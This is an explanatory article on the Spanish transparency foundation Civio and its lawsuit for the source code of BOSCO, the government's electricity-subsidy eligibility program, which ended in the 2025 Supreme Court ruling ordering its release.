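# Civio and the lawsuit over the source code of BOSCO, Spain's electricity subsidy software

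## What is Civio and how does it work?

Fundación Ciudadana Civio is a non-profit foundation in Madrid. Its journalists and programmers investigate Spanish public institutions and press them to open their records, and the foundation goes to court when a public body refuses to hand over information. Its most visible case concerns BOSCO, the government program that decides who qualifies for the bono social, a discount on electricity bills that Spanish law gives to vulnerable consumers. In September 2018 Civio asked for BOSCO's source code, the program's instructions in a form programmers can read. On 11 September 2025, after seven years of refusals, the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. By then Civio had spent more than a decade making similar demands about pardons, public contracts, medicine prices and police software.

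### Founders, staff and money

David Cabo, a software engineer, and Jacobo Elosua, a former investment banker, set up the foundation before a Madrid notary on 20 December 2011, with an endowment of €48,000. The education ministry registered it on 3 February 2012, according to *Orden ECD/325/2012* (2012) in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), Spain's official gazette. Its sole purpose was to improve the quality of Spanish democracy through technology, communication, research and development. Spain had no freedom of information law at the time. Cabo had been living in Britain, which had one, and wanted "to do something like that" at home, he told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) for its mid-2025 profile, *Civio*.

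The founders first expected that publishing data would have some effect by itself. Eva Belmonte, who joined from the newspaper *El Mundo* in 2012, recalls that they came to realize they also had to tell a story with the data. She and Cabo now run Civio as co-directors, with Elosua as president, and Civio's *Who are we* lists a team of eleven. Civio's statutes allow up to fifteen trustees and give the founders control over who they are. Cabo and Elosua are trustees by right, and they choose the others by unanimous agreement.

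In a management report it published before the audit, Civio estimated its 2025 income at about €505,800 and its spending at €509,200. About 44% of the income (€222,000) came from private grants and support, and 42% (about €216,000) came from donations by members and other individuals. Another 9% came from technical services and training, and 2% from a European Union journalism project. The number of paying members rose from 1,982 to 2,297 over the year.

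The report names Civitates, Limelight and the European AI Fund among the private funders without giving amounts. Civio's *Clear accounts* gives the latest breakdown by funder, for 2024: €95,000 from Civitates, a European fund for independent journalism, about €70,000 from the Open Society Foundations, €60,000 from the Limelight Foundation, just under €30,000 from the European AI Fund, and about €55,000 of EU money. Two of these grants were for specific work on algorithms. The European AI Fund paid for investigating automated processes in public administration, and the Open Society Foundations paid for monitoring how Europe regulates AI in public services.

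Civio accepts no anonymous donations and has paid for voluntary audits since 2015, but it takes corporate money. Google's Digital News Initiative gave it €50,000 across 2018 and 2019, and a Meta training programme gave it about €19,400 in 2022.

### From a request to a lawsuit

Civio's reporters ask public bodies for documents, search contracts and the gazette, and build a database when none exists. Sometimes they have to produce the evidence themselves. To find out whether anyone answered the helpline for Spain's minimum income benefit, Cabo programmed a robot to call it every thirty minutes, and nobody picked up for 17 days. The story is on the 2024 shortlist of the European Press Prize, according to the prize's *David Cabo*.

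Many of Civio's investigations also produce a tool. The team spent three months working out the rules of the bono social, then built an application that lets people check whether they qualify. Civio told GIJN that people had used it more than 1.5 million times since 2019, and that one charity had set up a call centre around it and helped 17,000 people apply.

The requests rely on the Transparency Act (Law 19/2013), which took effect in December 2014 and gives everyone in Spain a right of access to public information. This means any content or document, in any format, that a public body holds and that it made or acquired in the course of its functions. A ministry can grant a request, declare it inadmissible (for example, because it is abusive) or refuse it under one of the limits in article 14, such as harm to the investigation of crimes. If the ministry doesn't answer, the law treats its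 silence as a refusal, which the applicant can challenge. In a case unconnected with Civio, someone asked the Interior Ministry about an identity-checking service on 25 February 2024 and filed a complaint on 11 April, with no reply on record, according to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2024).

The Transparency Council is an independent authority that hears complaints when a ministry refuses a request for information. It sends the complaint to the ministry, collects the file and the ministry's arguments, and decides. Under article 14.2, a ministry that invokes a limit on access must show that the limit is justified and proportionate, and weigh it against the public interest in the case at hand (the balancing test). The Council's decision can be challenged in court.

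Belmonte estimates that the first stage takes about a year and a trial another four, by which time the information may no longer matter. She says Civio often litigates "more to set a precedent than for the content itself". In March 2020, Civio announced one such precedent, a court victory that gave access to information produced before the Act took effect.

Winning a ruling does not guarantee getting the documents, either. Civio counted 324 Transparency Council rulings that central government had not complied with between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 more at regional and local level. When Civio asked ministries who their political advisers were, only four of 22 supplied a full list after more than a year, and some cited national security.

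### The gazette, pardons, contracts and medicines

Belmonte began reading the BOE for stories before she joined Civio, and the foundation has turned this into a daily service called *El BOE nuestro de cada día* ("our daily gazette"). The articles explain who a new rule affects and when it starts to apply. Topics include bans on cutting off electricity to vulnerable households, scholarship deadlines and changes to income tax.

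Civio also used the gazette to build the Pardonometer (*El Indultómetro*), one of its early projects. The government publishes every pardon there, but the press had noticed them only when one caused a scandal. Civio extracted them all and made them searchable by crime and year. Pardons then fell sharply, and Belmonte credits the database because it showed that a supposedly exceptional measure was routine. Civio's chart, which GIJN reproduces, shows that the fall followed the database's release, but the government may have had other reasons to pardon fewer people.

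Civio regards Spain's 2017 public procurement law as a legislative success. According to the dates in Civio's *News*, political parties took up its transparency measures as amendments to the bill in June 2017, and Congress had passed the law by late October. Civio then compared the text with its own list and found most of its recommendations in it, "either directly or indirectly". Counting indirect matches is generous, and nobody outside Civio appears to have repeated the comparison. A smaller result is more clear-cut, though it too rests on Civio's account. In 2025, after Civio's reporting, the town of San Fernando de Henares cancelled a €9,306 order for bulletproof vests from an Israeli company. The town had signed the order on the day of the decree banning defence trade with Israel.

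Civio wants to see how the Health Ministry negotiates the prices and public financing of medicines with pharmaceutical companies. At the start of 2026, two of its cases on the subject were still pending before the Supreme Court.

A housing story from September 2026 is a simple example of Civio's method. The state housing body Casa 47 had just opened a portal with 645 homes for rent. For Civio's *El salario mínimo no permite optar a una vivienda de Casa 47* (2026), Ter García checked the requirements for each home and found that the lowest income accepted for any of them was €16,800 net a year. The minimum wage was €17,094 before deductions and less than €16,800 after them, so a person living alone on it could not apply for any of the homes, even though 36 of the cheapest had only one bedroom. The finding comes from the portal's own listings, so readers don't have to take Civio's word for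 it.

### Thirteen years on lobbying rules

Since 2013 Civio has campaigned for public registers of lobbyists and for officials to publish their diaries. It is a lobbyist itself, and the competition authority (CNMC) lists it in its register of interest groups as *Fundación Ciudadana Civio*. It started with city halls and worked on the rules that Madrid and Córdoba adopted, according to recommendations it sent to Congress in May 2017 (Civio, 2017). Civio wanted more than a register. In objections to one set of rules, it complained that officials could still meet unregistered lobbyists without penalty, and that a lobbyist could keep an exchange secret just by calling it confidential.

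A government bill to regulate lobbying reached Congress in January 2025. Civio worked on it with parliamentary groups and asked for a record of who had met whom, about which decision and with which documents, as well as independent oversight and sanctions strong enough to deter violations. The bill then stayed in committee for almost a year, as Belmonte wrote in Civio's *El Gobierno aprueba vía decreto ley la regulación del lobby* (2026). On 25 August 2026 the government bypassed the committee by issuing a decree-law, which takes effect immediately but which Congress must then confirm.

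The decree came close to what Civio had asked for. Under the BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 21/2026* (2026), the Transparency Council would run a public register of interest groups and punish breaches. Each new regulation would come with a report on the lobbying behind it, including the names of the officials contacted and the papers the lobbyists had given them.

It is hard to say how much of this was Civio's doing. In the preamble, the government cites recommendations from the OECD and the Council of Europe, and justifies the urgency by pointing to EU recovery money that depended on having such a law. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) added that the text incorporated amendments to the stalled bill. Civio's work with the parties could have influenced the text only through those amendments.

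The government's lobbying decree lasted 22 days. On 16 September, the conservative PP, the far-right Vox and the Catalan party Junts voted it down, as reported in Europa Press' *El Congreso tumba la ley de 'lobbies' del Gobierno* (2026). The count was 155 in favour and 179 against, with 12 abstentions, according to El Imparcial's *Nuevo fiasco parlamentario del Gobierno*.

### VeriPol and other public algorithms

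BOSCO is one of several government systems that Civio has tried to make more transparent. In 2025 it reported on a skin-cancer detection system, trained almost exclusively on data from white people, that missed one in three melanomas and mistook one in five harmless moles for cancer. It also studied the risk table that Spanish prisons use when deciding on temporary leave. The table has not been updated since 1993. Civio read 250 court decisions involving the table and built a simulator to show readers how the scoring works.

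Apart from BOSCO, the case Civio has pursued longest in this field is VeriPol, a program that the National Police introduced in 2018 to detect false robbery reports. According to Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police*, the idea came from Miguel Camacho-Collados, a police inspector frustrated by invented robberies. He and a group of university researchers analysed 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, 534 true and 588 false. They removed words that were very rare or nearly universal, then used statistical regression to find which of the remaining words were associated with lying. In the examples in Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), "lawyer", "insurance" and "barely" made a report more likely to be classified as false, while mentions of a bus or a number plate made it more likely to be classified as true.

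The police advertised an accuracy of more than 90%. In a 2017 trial in Malaga and Murcia, the complainant confessed in 83.54% of the cases that VeriPol had flagged. That rate is high, but it covers only flagged reports, so it doesn't show how many false reports the program missed. Confessions are also a questionable measure if the interviewing officers knew what the program had concluded. Two years after the launch, it was still unclear whether the tool worked as intended, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*.

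On 9 February 2023, Civio asked the Interior Ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications, its use cases and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry rejected the request as abusive on 17 March. It argued that the material was not public information and that publishing it would in any case harm criminal investigations. It later added that VeriPol only assisted the officer, who made the final decision.

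The Transparency Council sided with Civio over VeriPol on 31 October, in the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023). It held that information about a computer application is clearly public information, and that the ministry had given no reasons for the harm it feared. The Council said this applied even though an officer makes the final decision, because people need to know how such programs work in order to hold anyone to account for decisions based on them. The Council had earlier refused Civio the source code of BOSCO, but for VeriPol Civio had asked for specifications, not code. After the ruling, the ministry sent only links to press releases about VeriPol's launch and a prize the project had won.

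A more thorough study, coordinated by Lucía Martínez Garay, came from the University of Valencia in September 2024 (Martínez Garay, in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*). According to Civio, the researchers objected that the training sample was tiny compared with the roughly 60,000 violent robberies that Spain registers each year. They also pointed out that police officers write the reports, so VeriPol was analysing the officer's wording rather than that of the person suspected of lying.

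Their most damaging criticism is of the premise that 57% of violent robbery reports are false, a figure that relied on the number of unsolved cases. In 2019 police ran 49,702 reports through VeriPol and, using the program along with other means, judged 2,338 false, or under 5%. If the premise had been right, officers using VeriPol would have missed more than nine in ten false reports. By 2022 police were running only 3,762 reports a year through it.

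In December 2024 Civio asked which police stations used VeriPol and how often. The ministry refused to release the usage data and replied that the police had stopped using the program on 21 October because it had no validity in judicial proceedings. In its management report, Civio asserts that the real problem was reliability. The Valencia study, published only weeks before the police stopped using VeriPol, makes this plausible, but the ministry has never said so. There is also no sign that Civio's requests led to the decision. Civio complained to the Transparency Council again about the withheld data, and in March 2025 it was still waiting for a ruling.

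## How does BOSCO decide, and what did Civio find wrong with it?

BOSCO compares an applicant's details with conditions set by regulation. It has no trained model, unlike VeriPol, which researchers derived from old police reports. *The Paradox of Efficiency* (Valdivia, 2022), an essay co-written with Civio's lawyer, describes BOSCO as a set of if-then rules: if a household's income is below a certain amount, the applicant qualifies, and otherwise not. Anyone who knows the regulation and the applicant's circumstances can therefore work out what BOSCO's answer should be. Civio began to suspect errors because some of BOSCO's answers differed from what the regulation required.

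### Who qualifies for the bono social

Spain introduced the bono social, its electricity discount, in 2009, and a 2017 decree gave it its present structure. The discount applies only to a person's main home. The applicant must hold the electricity contract, which must be on the regulated tariff that only reference retailers sell. *El bono social en energía* (Rodríguez, 2026) lists four ways to qualify, and an applicant needs only one of them.

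Most recipients qualify on income. The limit is a multiple of the IPREM, an index Spain uses to set income thresholds for public benefits, currently €8,400 a year. A person living alone can earn up to 1.5 times the IPREM. Each further adult in the household adds 0.3 to that multiple, and each child adds 0.5. The multiple rises by 1 if someone in the household has a recognised disability of at least 33%, is a victim of gender violence or terrorism, or has certain other circumstances, such as being a single parent. A household whose income is no more than half its limit counts as severely vulnerable and gets a larger discount. MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, the energy ministry's guide for consumers, lists the resulting amounts.

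| Household | Multiple of IPREM | Limit, vulnerable | Limit, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | 1.5 | €12,600 | €6,300 |
| One adult with a special circumstance | 2.5 | €21,000 | €10,500 |
| Two adults, one child | 2.3 | €19,320 | €9,660 |
| Two adults, two children | 2.8 | €23,520 | €11,760 |

The other three routes don't use these limits. A family with an official large-family certificate qualifies whatever it earns, and so does a household in which someone receives the minimum income benefit. The last route is for households in which everyone with an income draws the minimum retirement or permanent disability pension, with no more than €500 a year from other sources. All three groups must pass an income test to qualify for the severe grade.

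About 1.73 million households received the bono social in December 2025, just under 9% of the total. Rodríguez counts 1.15 million that qualified through their income, 454,000 large families, 77,000 households of pensioners on the minimum pension and 41,000 households on the minimum income benefit.

The standard discounts are 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones, but governments have changed them often. They began at 25% and 40% in 2017 and reached 65% and 80% during the energy crisis of 2022. In late February 2026 they returned to the standard rates after parliament failed to confirm a decree. A month later the government raised them to 42.5% and 57.5% in the BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 7/2026* (2026). Those rates last until 31 December, as Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2026) explains. Without an extension, the standard rates return in January, according to Qué!'s *Bono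 social eléctrico 2027* (2026). The discount on the electricity used applies only up to a yearly limit, which is 1,587 kWh for a person living alone.

### From application form to answer

An applicant sends the reference retailer a form, copies of the household members' identity documents, a certificate of who lives at the address and proof of how they are related. Large families also send their large-family certificate. Household members over 14 must authorise the checks on their data. If anything is missing, the retailer has 15 working days to ask for it.

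The energy ministry launched BOSCO in November 2017 so that electricity companies could check applicants without asking them for their tax data (Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital, *El Gobierno pone en marcha la aplicación informática del bono social*, 2017). Once an applicant's file is complete, the retailer has five working days to enter the details. BOSCO then looks up tax and social security records, applies the rules and returns a result within another five working days. For people who file a tax return, it uses taxable income from the latest year on record, so someone who has just lost a job may still appear to be earning a salary.

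BOSCO can find that the applicant meets the requirements, that the applicant doesn't meet them, or that it can't make the calculation. It can't make the calculation when the connected databases don't hold enough information, and the applicant then has to supply documents. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the ruling that ended Civio's case, attributes this account to the first court that heard it.

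BOSCO gives no reasons for a plain refusal, so the retailer may have none to pass on to the applicant. Yet MITECO tells consumers that the retailer must give its reasons or name the requirements it could not verify. In 2019 Civio listed the lack of information about refusals among the causes of the scheme's low take-up. A refused applicant can complain to the consumer authorities, whose decision binds the retailer, but it is hard to dispute a calculation without knowing which condition was not met.

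### Civio's eligibility tool

Civio built its own version of the rules before it asked for BOSCO's version. The 2017 decree had changed the conditions for the discount, and existing recipients had to reapply or lose it. By the end of May 2018 just over 500,000 people had reapplied, and about two million households stood to lose the discount that October, according to a Civio press release quoted by La Marea (2018). Civio blamed the complexity of the procedure.

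Civio developed the eligibility tool from the regulations with the CNMC, the competition regulator, which announced it to the press in the summer of 2018 (CNMC, 2018). Users of such a tool would have to enter the facts that the legal conditions depend on: who lives in the home, what they earn, whether they are pensioners or have a large-family certificate, and whether any special circumstance applies. Town halls, charities and news sites embedded the tool in their own pages. By July 2019 it had helped more than 300,000 people, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed*.

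Some of those users applied and were refused, although the tool had told them they were eligible. Civio received dozens of calls from people in this position.

A mismatch like this could mean that Civio misread the regulation, that the user entered this year's income while BOSCO used an earlier tax year, or that BOSCO is wrong. The tool can't show which, because it contains Civio's reading of the law and nothing from the ministry's program. Agreement between the two doesn't prove much either, since they could agree on every common type of household and differ on a rare one. Civio also couldn't test BOSCO systematically, because only retailers enter applications, and each one concerns a real household that has consented to the checks.

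Valdivia gives a hypothetical example of an error the code could reveal. In it, the law grants aid to households of more than four people who earn less than €15,000. A programmer reverses both comparison signs, so the program approves households of fewer than four who earn more than €15,000. An error this obvious would soon show up in the results. A similar error in a condition that affects few people might not, but a programmer could find it by reading the code.

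### The request and the Transparency Council's decision

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for four things:

- the program's technical specification
- the results of the tests that checked the program against its functional specification
- the source code of the version in use
- any other document that would help explain how the program worked

The ministry didn't answer, and on 27 November Civio complained to the Transparency Council. The ministry's explanation arrived in January 2019 and is in the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución 701/2018* (2019). Nobody had told Civio that the ministry's energy department had never accepted responsibility for the request, because it was about software, not energy. Nor had anyone told Civio that the department had passed the matter to the industry ministry's IT unit, which consulted the office in charge of digital administration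 because the answer could affect every program in every public body.

The ministry now objected to releasing anything. It argued that the specification and test results described security measures, so publishing them would endanger national and public security. It said the source code was not public information, because the Transparency Act covers "contents" and "documents" and a program is neither, and it quoted the dictionary definition of a computer program in support. It also said that disclosure would expose the program's weak points and put applicants' personal data at risk, and that outsiders could use the code to copy a program the state had developed. It had considered a partial release and concluded that this was impossible.

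On 18 February 2019, the Council rejected the security objections because the ministry had cited limits on disclosure without making even a minimal argument for applying them. It also rejected the personal data objection, reasoning that a description of how a program is built contains nobody's tax records and that test results should contain only statistics. It gave the ministry ten working days to hand over the specification, the test results and any other explanatory documents.

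The source code was the exception. The Council reasoned that code is a written text, that international treaties and European law protect software as they protect literary works, and that the intellectual property limit in the Transparency Act therefore covered it. This reasoning is weak. Earlier in the same decision, the Council had quoted several court judgments that require the balancing test. But in the passage on the code, as the Supreme Court later reproduced it, the Council established only that copyright exists. It didn't explain what the state would lose if people read the program, or why that loss would outweigh the interest in checking it. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* repeatedly asked the ministry whose copyright it was protecting and got no concrete answer.

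### Errors affecting widows and large families

The ministry gave Civio a functional analysis and a set of test cases. The functional analysis describes what the program does and how. The test cases list the situations an applicant might be in and the result BOSCO should return for each. Civio has since published both documents, along with other papers from the lawsuit, on the page for its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

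Civio compared the documents with the regulations and with what callers had reported, and concluded that BOSCO was turning down people who qualified. Civio later told the Supreme Court that BOSCO wrongly denied the bono social to widows and asked large families for consent that the regulations didn't require.

Neither Civio's summary nor the ruling gives a real applicant's figures, so this example is invented. A woman lives alone in 2019 on a widow's pension of €9,000 a year. She can't use the minimum-pension route, which covers only retirement and disability pensions, but she can qualify on income if she earns no more than one and a half times the IPREM. The IPREM is €7,519.59 a year, which makes the limit €11,279, so she qualifies. Ayuntamiento de Rivas (2020) gives that IPREM value for 2020, and it matches the monthly limit of €940 in AlgorithmWatch's 2019 article. She earns more than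 half the limit (€5,640), so she doesn't reach the severe grade. By law she should get 25% off her bill, or about €85 a year on AlgorithmWatch's estimate. If BOSCO treats her as Civio says it treated widows, it refuses her the discount.

BOSCO most likely classified her as a pensioner, found that she failed the pension test and never compared her income with the limit. AlgorithmWatch describes the reverse error, in which BOSCO rejects a retired widow who applies on income and exceeds the limit, without checking whether she qualifies through her status. Either way, BOSCO stopped after one route had failed, although the regulations require only one to succeed.

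The error for large families is simpler. Their certificate is enough for the basic discount, so their tax records matter only if they apply for the severe grade. Asking them to consent to checks the law doesn't require adds a form they could fill in incorrectly, and an incomplete application can't go forward.

If the documents showed BOSCO rejecting eligible people, as Civio says, then at least some of the mistakes came from the program's design, not from programming errors, and could be found without the source code. Civio still wanted the code because the documents can't show whether the programmers followed the design everywhere else. The first court read the same two documents and saw no basis for the claim that BOSCO made errors.

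Civio says it worked with the authorities in 2018 and 2019 to fix some of the problems, and that the administration was willing to discuss improvements to the scheme even while withholding the code. Civio doesn't specify in its account which errors the ministry corrected, or when.

### How many people were affected

Nobody has published a count of wrongful refusals. AlgorithmWatch reported that more than half a million applicants had been refused by the end of 2018, and attributed "some of them at least" to BOSCO. Many of the others may not have qualified.

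Civio's own figures from 2019 are more dramatic, but they measure overall take-up of the discount. Civio wrote that only 1.1 million people out of a possible 5.5 million were receiving it, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. It blamed a combination of the complicated procedure, the faulty software and the lack of information about refusals. AlgorithmWatch's slightly different totals put an upper limit on BOSCO's share of the shortfall. It reported 4.5 million eligible people and almost 1.5 million approved, a gap of about three million. Even if every one of the half million refusals had been wrong, they would explain only about a sixth of that gap. Most of the people who missed out had never applied, so BOSCO had never checked them.

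Take-up was still low years later. EsadeEcPol (2024) estimated that 24.5% of eligible households received the bono social in 2022. The rate was 45.5% among large families, one of the two groups in Civio's complaint, and 9.2% among retired people on the minimum pension. These rates don't distinguish people whom BOSCO refused from people who never heard of the discount or gave up on the paperwork. To find out how many people BOSCO wrongly refused, the ministry would have to review the rejected applications.

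## Why did two courts refuse the source code and the Supreme Court order its release?

The Transparency Council's 2019 decision gave Civio BOSCO's design documents but not its source code, so the lawsuit that followed was about the code alone. It went through three courts:

- 30 December 2021: Central Administrative Court no. 8, which hears challenges to central government bodies, rules against Civio.
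- 30 April 2024: The Audiencia Nacional, the national court that hears appeals from it, upholds that judgment.
- 27 November 2024: The Supreme Court admits Civio's cassation appeal, an appeal limited to points of law.
- 8 July 2025: The Supreme Court holds a public hearing.
- 11 September 2025: The Supreme Court issues ruling 1119/2025 in Civio's favour.

The judges voted on 9 September, the date that Civio gives for the judgment, but the ruling itself bears the date of 11 September.

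The Transparency Council, whose decision had started the case, had changed its position on public algorithms in other disputes, and it withdrew as a party before the Supreme Court. That left the State Attorney, who represents the government in court, as Civio's only opponent. The government itself was divided. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, Carme Artigas, then secretary of state for digitalization, had said publicly that she was "very dissatisfied with the BOSCO case" and had denied that opening the code would harm data protection or intellectual property.

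### Is the code a regulation?

One of Civio's arguments was that copyright didn't cover BOSCO at all. Spain's Intellectual Property Act doesn't protect laws, regulations, court decisions or the acts of public bodies, and Civio argued that BOSCO belonged on this list. The program turns the bono social regulations into instructions, retailers must follow its results, and no official takes part. In practice, the code is therefore the rule that governs an application. If the regulations entitle a widow to the discount but the program rejects her application, she doesn't get it.

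The State Attorney replied that the conditions for the bono social are already public in the Electricity Sector Act and the 2017 decree, and that BOSCO is only a tool for checking whether applicants meet them. The first court had taken the same view, holding that the code is neither a rule nor an administrative act.

The Supreme Court also agreed with the State that copyright applied to BOSCO. Spanish law lists computer programs among the works that copyright protects, and the Court of Justice of the European Union treats source code as one of the forms in which a program is expressed. The Supreme Court had little left to decide on this point, because Civio had already conceded it at the July hearing.

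If Civio had won on this point, the copyright objection would have failed for every government program that works like BOSCO. Civio instead had to win the balancing test, which depends on the facts of each case. But the Court kept part of Civio's idea, describing the code as an attempt to translate the regulations into computer language. It later relied on this description to explain why the public has an interest in checking the translation.

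### Copyright and the balancing test

Like the Transparency Council in 2019, the Audiencia Nacional thought copyright alone was enough reason to refuse access to the source code. It noted that Spanish law counts intellectual property among the state's assets and expressly recognises the government's rights over software that its departments develop. It saw no basis for denying a public body the protection that any other author has.

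Civio objected that this turned a limit into an absolute bar. Copyright covers most of what a government writes, including reports and databases. In its summary of the appeal, *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake*, Civio warned that ministries could then withhold practically any document they produced.

The Supreme Court accepted the objection. Its earlier case law required courts to read the limits in the Transparency Act narrowly, because the Act defines the right of access broadly. A ministry may invoke its copyright in a document, but the balancing test still applies. The State feared that outsiders might use or exploit the program without permission, but the Court held that a "mere risk" of this kind could not justify a refusal by itself.

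In favor of release, the Court considered the purpose of the program. BOSCO determines who receives help against energy poverty, so whether it follows the regulations matters to some of the poorest households in the country. Civio wanted the code to check this. The Court also considered who was asking, and applied the criteria that the European Court of Human Rights set out in 2016 in a case brought by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee: the purpose of the request, the public interest of the information, the applicant's role as a watchdog, and whether the information already exists. Civio met all four. Spanish law doesn't require applicants to meet them, since anyone may ask for public information without giving a reason, but a good reason counts in favor of release.

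The Court then considered the purpose of copyright, which is to give authors a temporary monopoly so that they can recover their costs and have an incentive to create more. These aims carry much less weight for BOSCO. The administration created the program because electricity regulations required it to, uses it to perform a public duty, and doesn't sell it in competition with anyone. On this reasoning, a company that licenses its software to several governments would have a stronger case against disclosure, because it could lose customers. The Court didn't have to decide such a case.

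### Security

Two expert reports persuaded the lower courts that disclosure would be dangerous. In one, the industry ministry's IT unit, which runs BOSCO for the energy ministry, warned that someone who studied the code might find a flaw that nobody else knew about. The ministry would have no patch ready and might not notice the attack. An intruder could then read or alter applicants' records, which include their income and any disability or history of gender violence, or try to get into other government databases. In the other report, the National Cryptologic Centre, which is responsible for protecting government computer systems, stated that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe, and that the risk is greater if the application handles sensitive information.

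Civio countered in *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* that only electricity companies can reach BOSCO, and only from controlled environments. It added that reading the code shouldn't give anyone access to the tax agency's records, because good engineering practice keeps passwords in separate configuration files. But the Audiencia Nacional held that Civio had not disproved the reports and could have brought evidence of its own.

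This limited what Civio could argue in cassation, where the Supreme Court takes the facts as the lower courts found them. The State Attorney maintained that the risk was now an established fact and that this settled the case. The Court agreed that it couldn't reopen the finding that disclosure creates vulnerabilities. But whether those vulnerabilities justify a refusal is a legal question, and the Court found that the Audiencia Nacional had never weighed them against anything.

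The Court then used the Cryptologic Centre's report against the State. If disclosure makes the flaws of any application more serious, the risk applies to all source code, not just BOSCO's. If that risk were enough to justify refusal, no public body would ever have to release code, and the security limit would become the absolute bar that article 14.2 rules out. A ministry that wants to refuse must therefore show why the danger in its own case outweighs the interest in access.

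The industry ministry's report was more detailed, but it mainly covered the consequences of an attack. The passages that the Audiencia Nacional relied on describe what an intruder could do after finding a flaw. They don't identify anything in BOSCO's design that makes a serious flaw likely, or explain why the ministry couldn't check the code for flaws before releasing it. The Supreme Court said that such risks are generally foreseeable and that designers can strengthen a system against them. It concluded that the State hadn't described the risks well enough.

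The lower courts had also cited the limits that protect government inspections, economic policy and confidential decision-making, but the Supreme Court found no reasoning to support applying them. The rules on personal data didn't prevent disclosure either, because the code contains no applicant's data. Someone might use the code to steal data, but that was part of the security risk the Court had already considered.

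The Court added that openness can also make software safer. Developers who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to take more care, and independent readers may find flaws in time for them to be fixed. The Court cited as an example Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code the Spanish government published during the pandemic. European data protection authorities had recommended publishing the code of such apps so that as many people as possible could examine it.

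Radar COVID is good evidence against the claim that a government can never safely publish code connected with sensitive information. It is weaker evidence about BOSCO, because a contact-tracing app doesn't look up tax and social security records. The Court's argument that openness improves security is as general as the Cryptologic Centre's warning, and the Court acknowledged that the benefits were potential. But it didn't have to prove that disclosure would make BOSCO safer, because the Transparency Act requires the body that refuses access to justify the refusal. The State had offered little beyond the general risk.

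The State Attorney had called BOSCO merely auxiliary to play down its legal importance. The Supreme Court counted this description against the State, replying that a security problem in an auxiliary program would be confined to a narrow operation, the processing of one electricity discount. It weighed that risk against legality, equal treatment and public trust, and found that the interest in access prevailed.

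### Are documents and individual complaints enough?

The first court thought Civio didn't need the code because the functional analysis and the test cases were enough to see how the system worked and whether it worked correctly. The judge also thought Civio's claim that the system made errors had no basis. Civio complained that the judge had assumed the program followed the regulations without examining the code or having anyone else check it.

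The judge added that when BOSCO reports that it can't make the calculation, this isn't a refusal, because the applicant can supply documents. The distinction is doubtful, because the ministerial order on the bono social, which the Tribunal Supremo quotes, requires the retailer to reject the application in that situation and tell the applicant why. According to Civio, large families who hadn't agreed to the unnecessary income check got this result.

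Both lower courts also relied on the applicant's right to challenge a refusal of the subsidy. They reasoned that BOSCO is a tool officials use at one stage of a procedure. In their view, a decision is lawful if it complies with the regulations, however the administration reached it, and a court can check this without seeing the code. The State Attorney said the applicant has to prove that the household meets the legal conditions, not that the program malfunctioned.

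This is a reasonable account for a single household, since a judge with the family's tax return and the 2017 decree can work out whether the family qualifies. But Civio's appeal was about the whole system. Civio argued that people have a right to know the rules that public bodies apply to them, and that judges can't properly review automated decisions if the program is secret. It cited a 2019 judgment in which the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that judges must be able to examine the code of public algorithms.

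A decision by Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, undermined the claim that BOSCO was only a tool. On 6 November 2024 the agency classified BOSCO's results as individual automated decisions under article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that a program makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The agency found that BOSCO decides whether an application meets the requirements, rather than just looking up information, and that this affects people's rights. Neither lower court could consider the AEPD's decision because both had already ruled.

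The Supreme Court cited the AEPD and reached the same conclusion from the bono social regulations. Retailers pass on only what the Court called a green or red flag, without giving reasons for a red one. The Court thought it reasonable to keep the reasons from retailers, which don't need to see a customer's private circumstances. But applicants have no other way to learn the reasons, which makes it harder to complain effectively.

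Spanish law requires public bodies to give reasons for many of their decisions, and the Court held that automation doesn't remove this duty. For a decision by BOSCO, the reasons are in the conditions that the programmers wrote into the code. A faulty line of code produces the same wrong answer for everyone in the same situation, while an official who misreads a rule may affect a few cases. A successful complaint corrects the result for one household and may leave the fault in the code. The Court also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly, so outside scrutiny depended largely on access to the code.

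For these reasons the Court concluded that the ministry's functional explanation was not enough, and that only the code would allow an exact, detailed check of whether BOSCO's instructions match the regulations. Tahirí Moreno (2025) disagrees in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, arguing that Civio could verify errors without the code.

The Court is right that design documents can't prove what the programmers wrote, but outsiders could also find discrepancies by testing the software. The ministry could let them enter thousands of invented households into a copy of BOSCO and compare the results with the regulations. This would catch many errors, though it could miss one that appears only in a combination of circumstances nobody thought to test. The Court didn't discuss this option, and the State hadn't offered it.

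The Court also didn't rule on whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone. It recorded Civio's claims about widows and large families only as part of Civio's case. The public interest in checking the program was enough to justify releasing the code, so Civio didn't have to prove there were errors before it could search the code for them.

### Late objections and partial access

Civio lost on one procedural point. It argued that the State was unfairly changing the dispute by raising security and other limits in court, because the Transparency Council's decision had defined the dispute and the Council had withheld the code only because of copyright.

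The Supreme Court rejected this argument for two reasons. The ministry had already raised national and public security before the Council, which had considered and rejected both. The law on administrative trials also allows either side to make new arguments in court, as long as the other side can respond and propose evidence.

By agreeing with the State on this point, the Court also made its ruling more useful to later applicants. If Civio had won the point, the Court would have ruled only on copyright, and a ministry could have raised security again in the next case.

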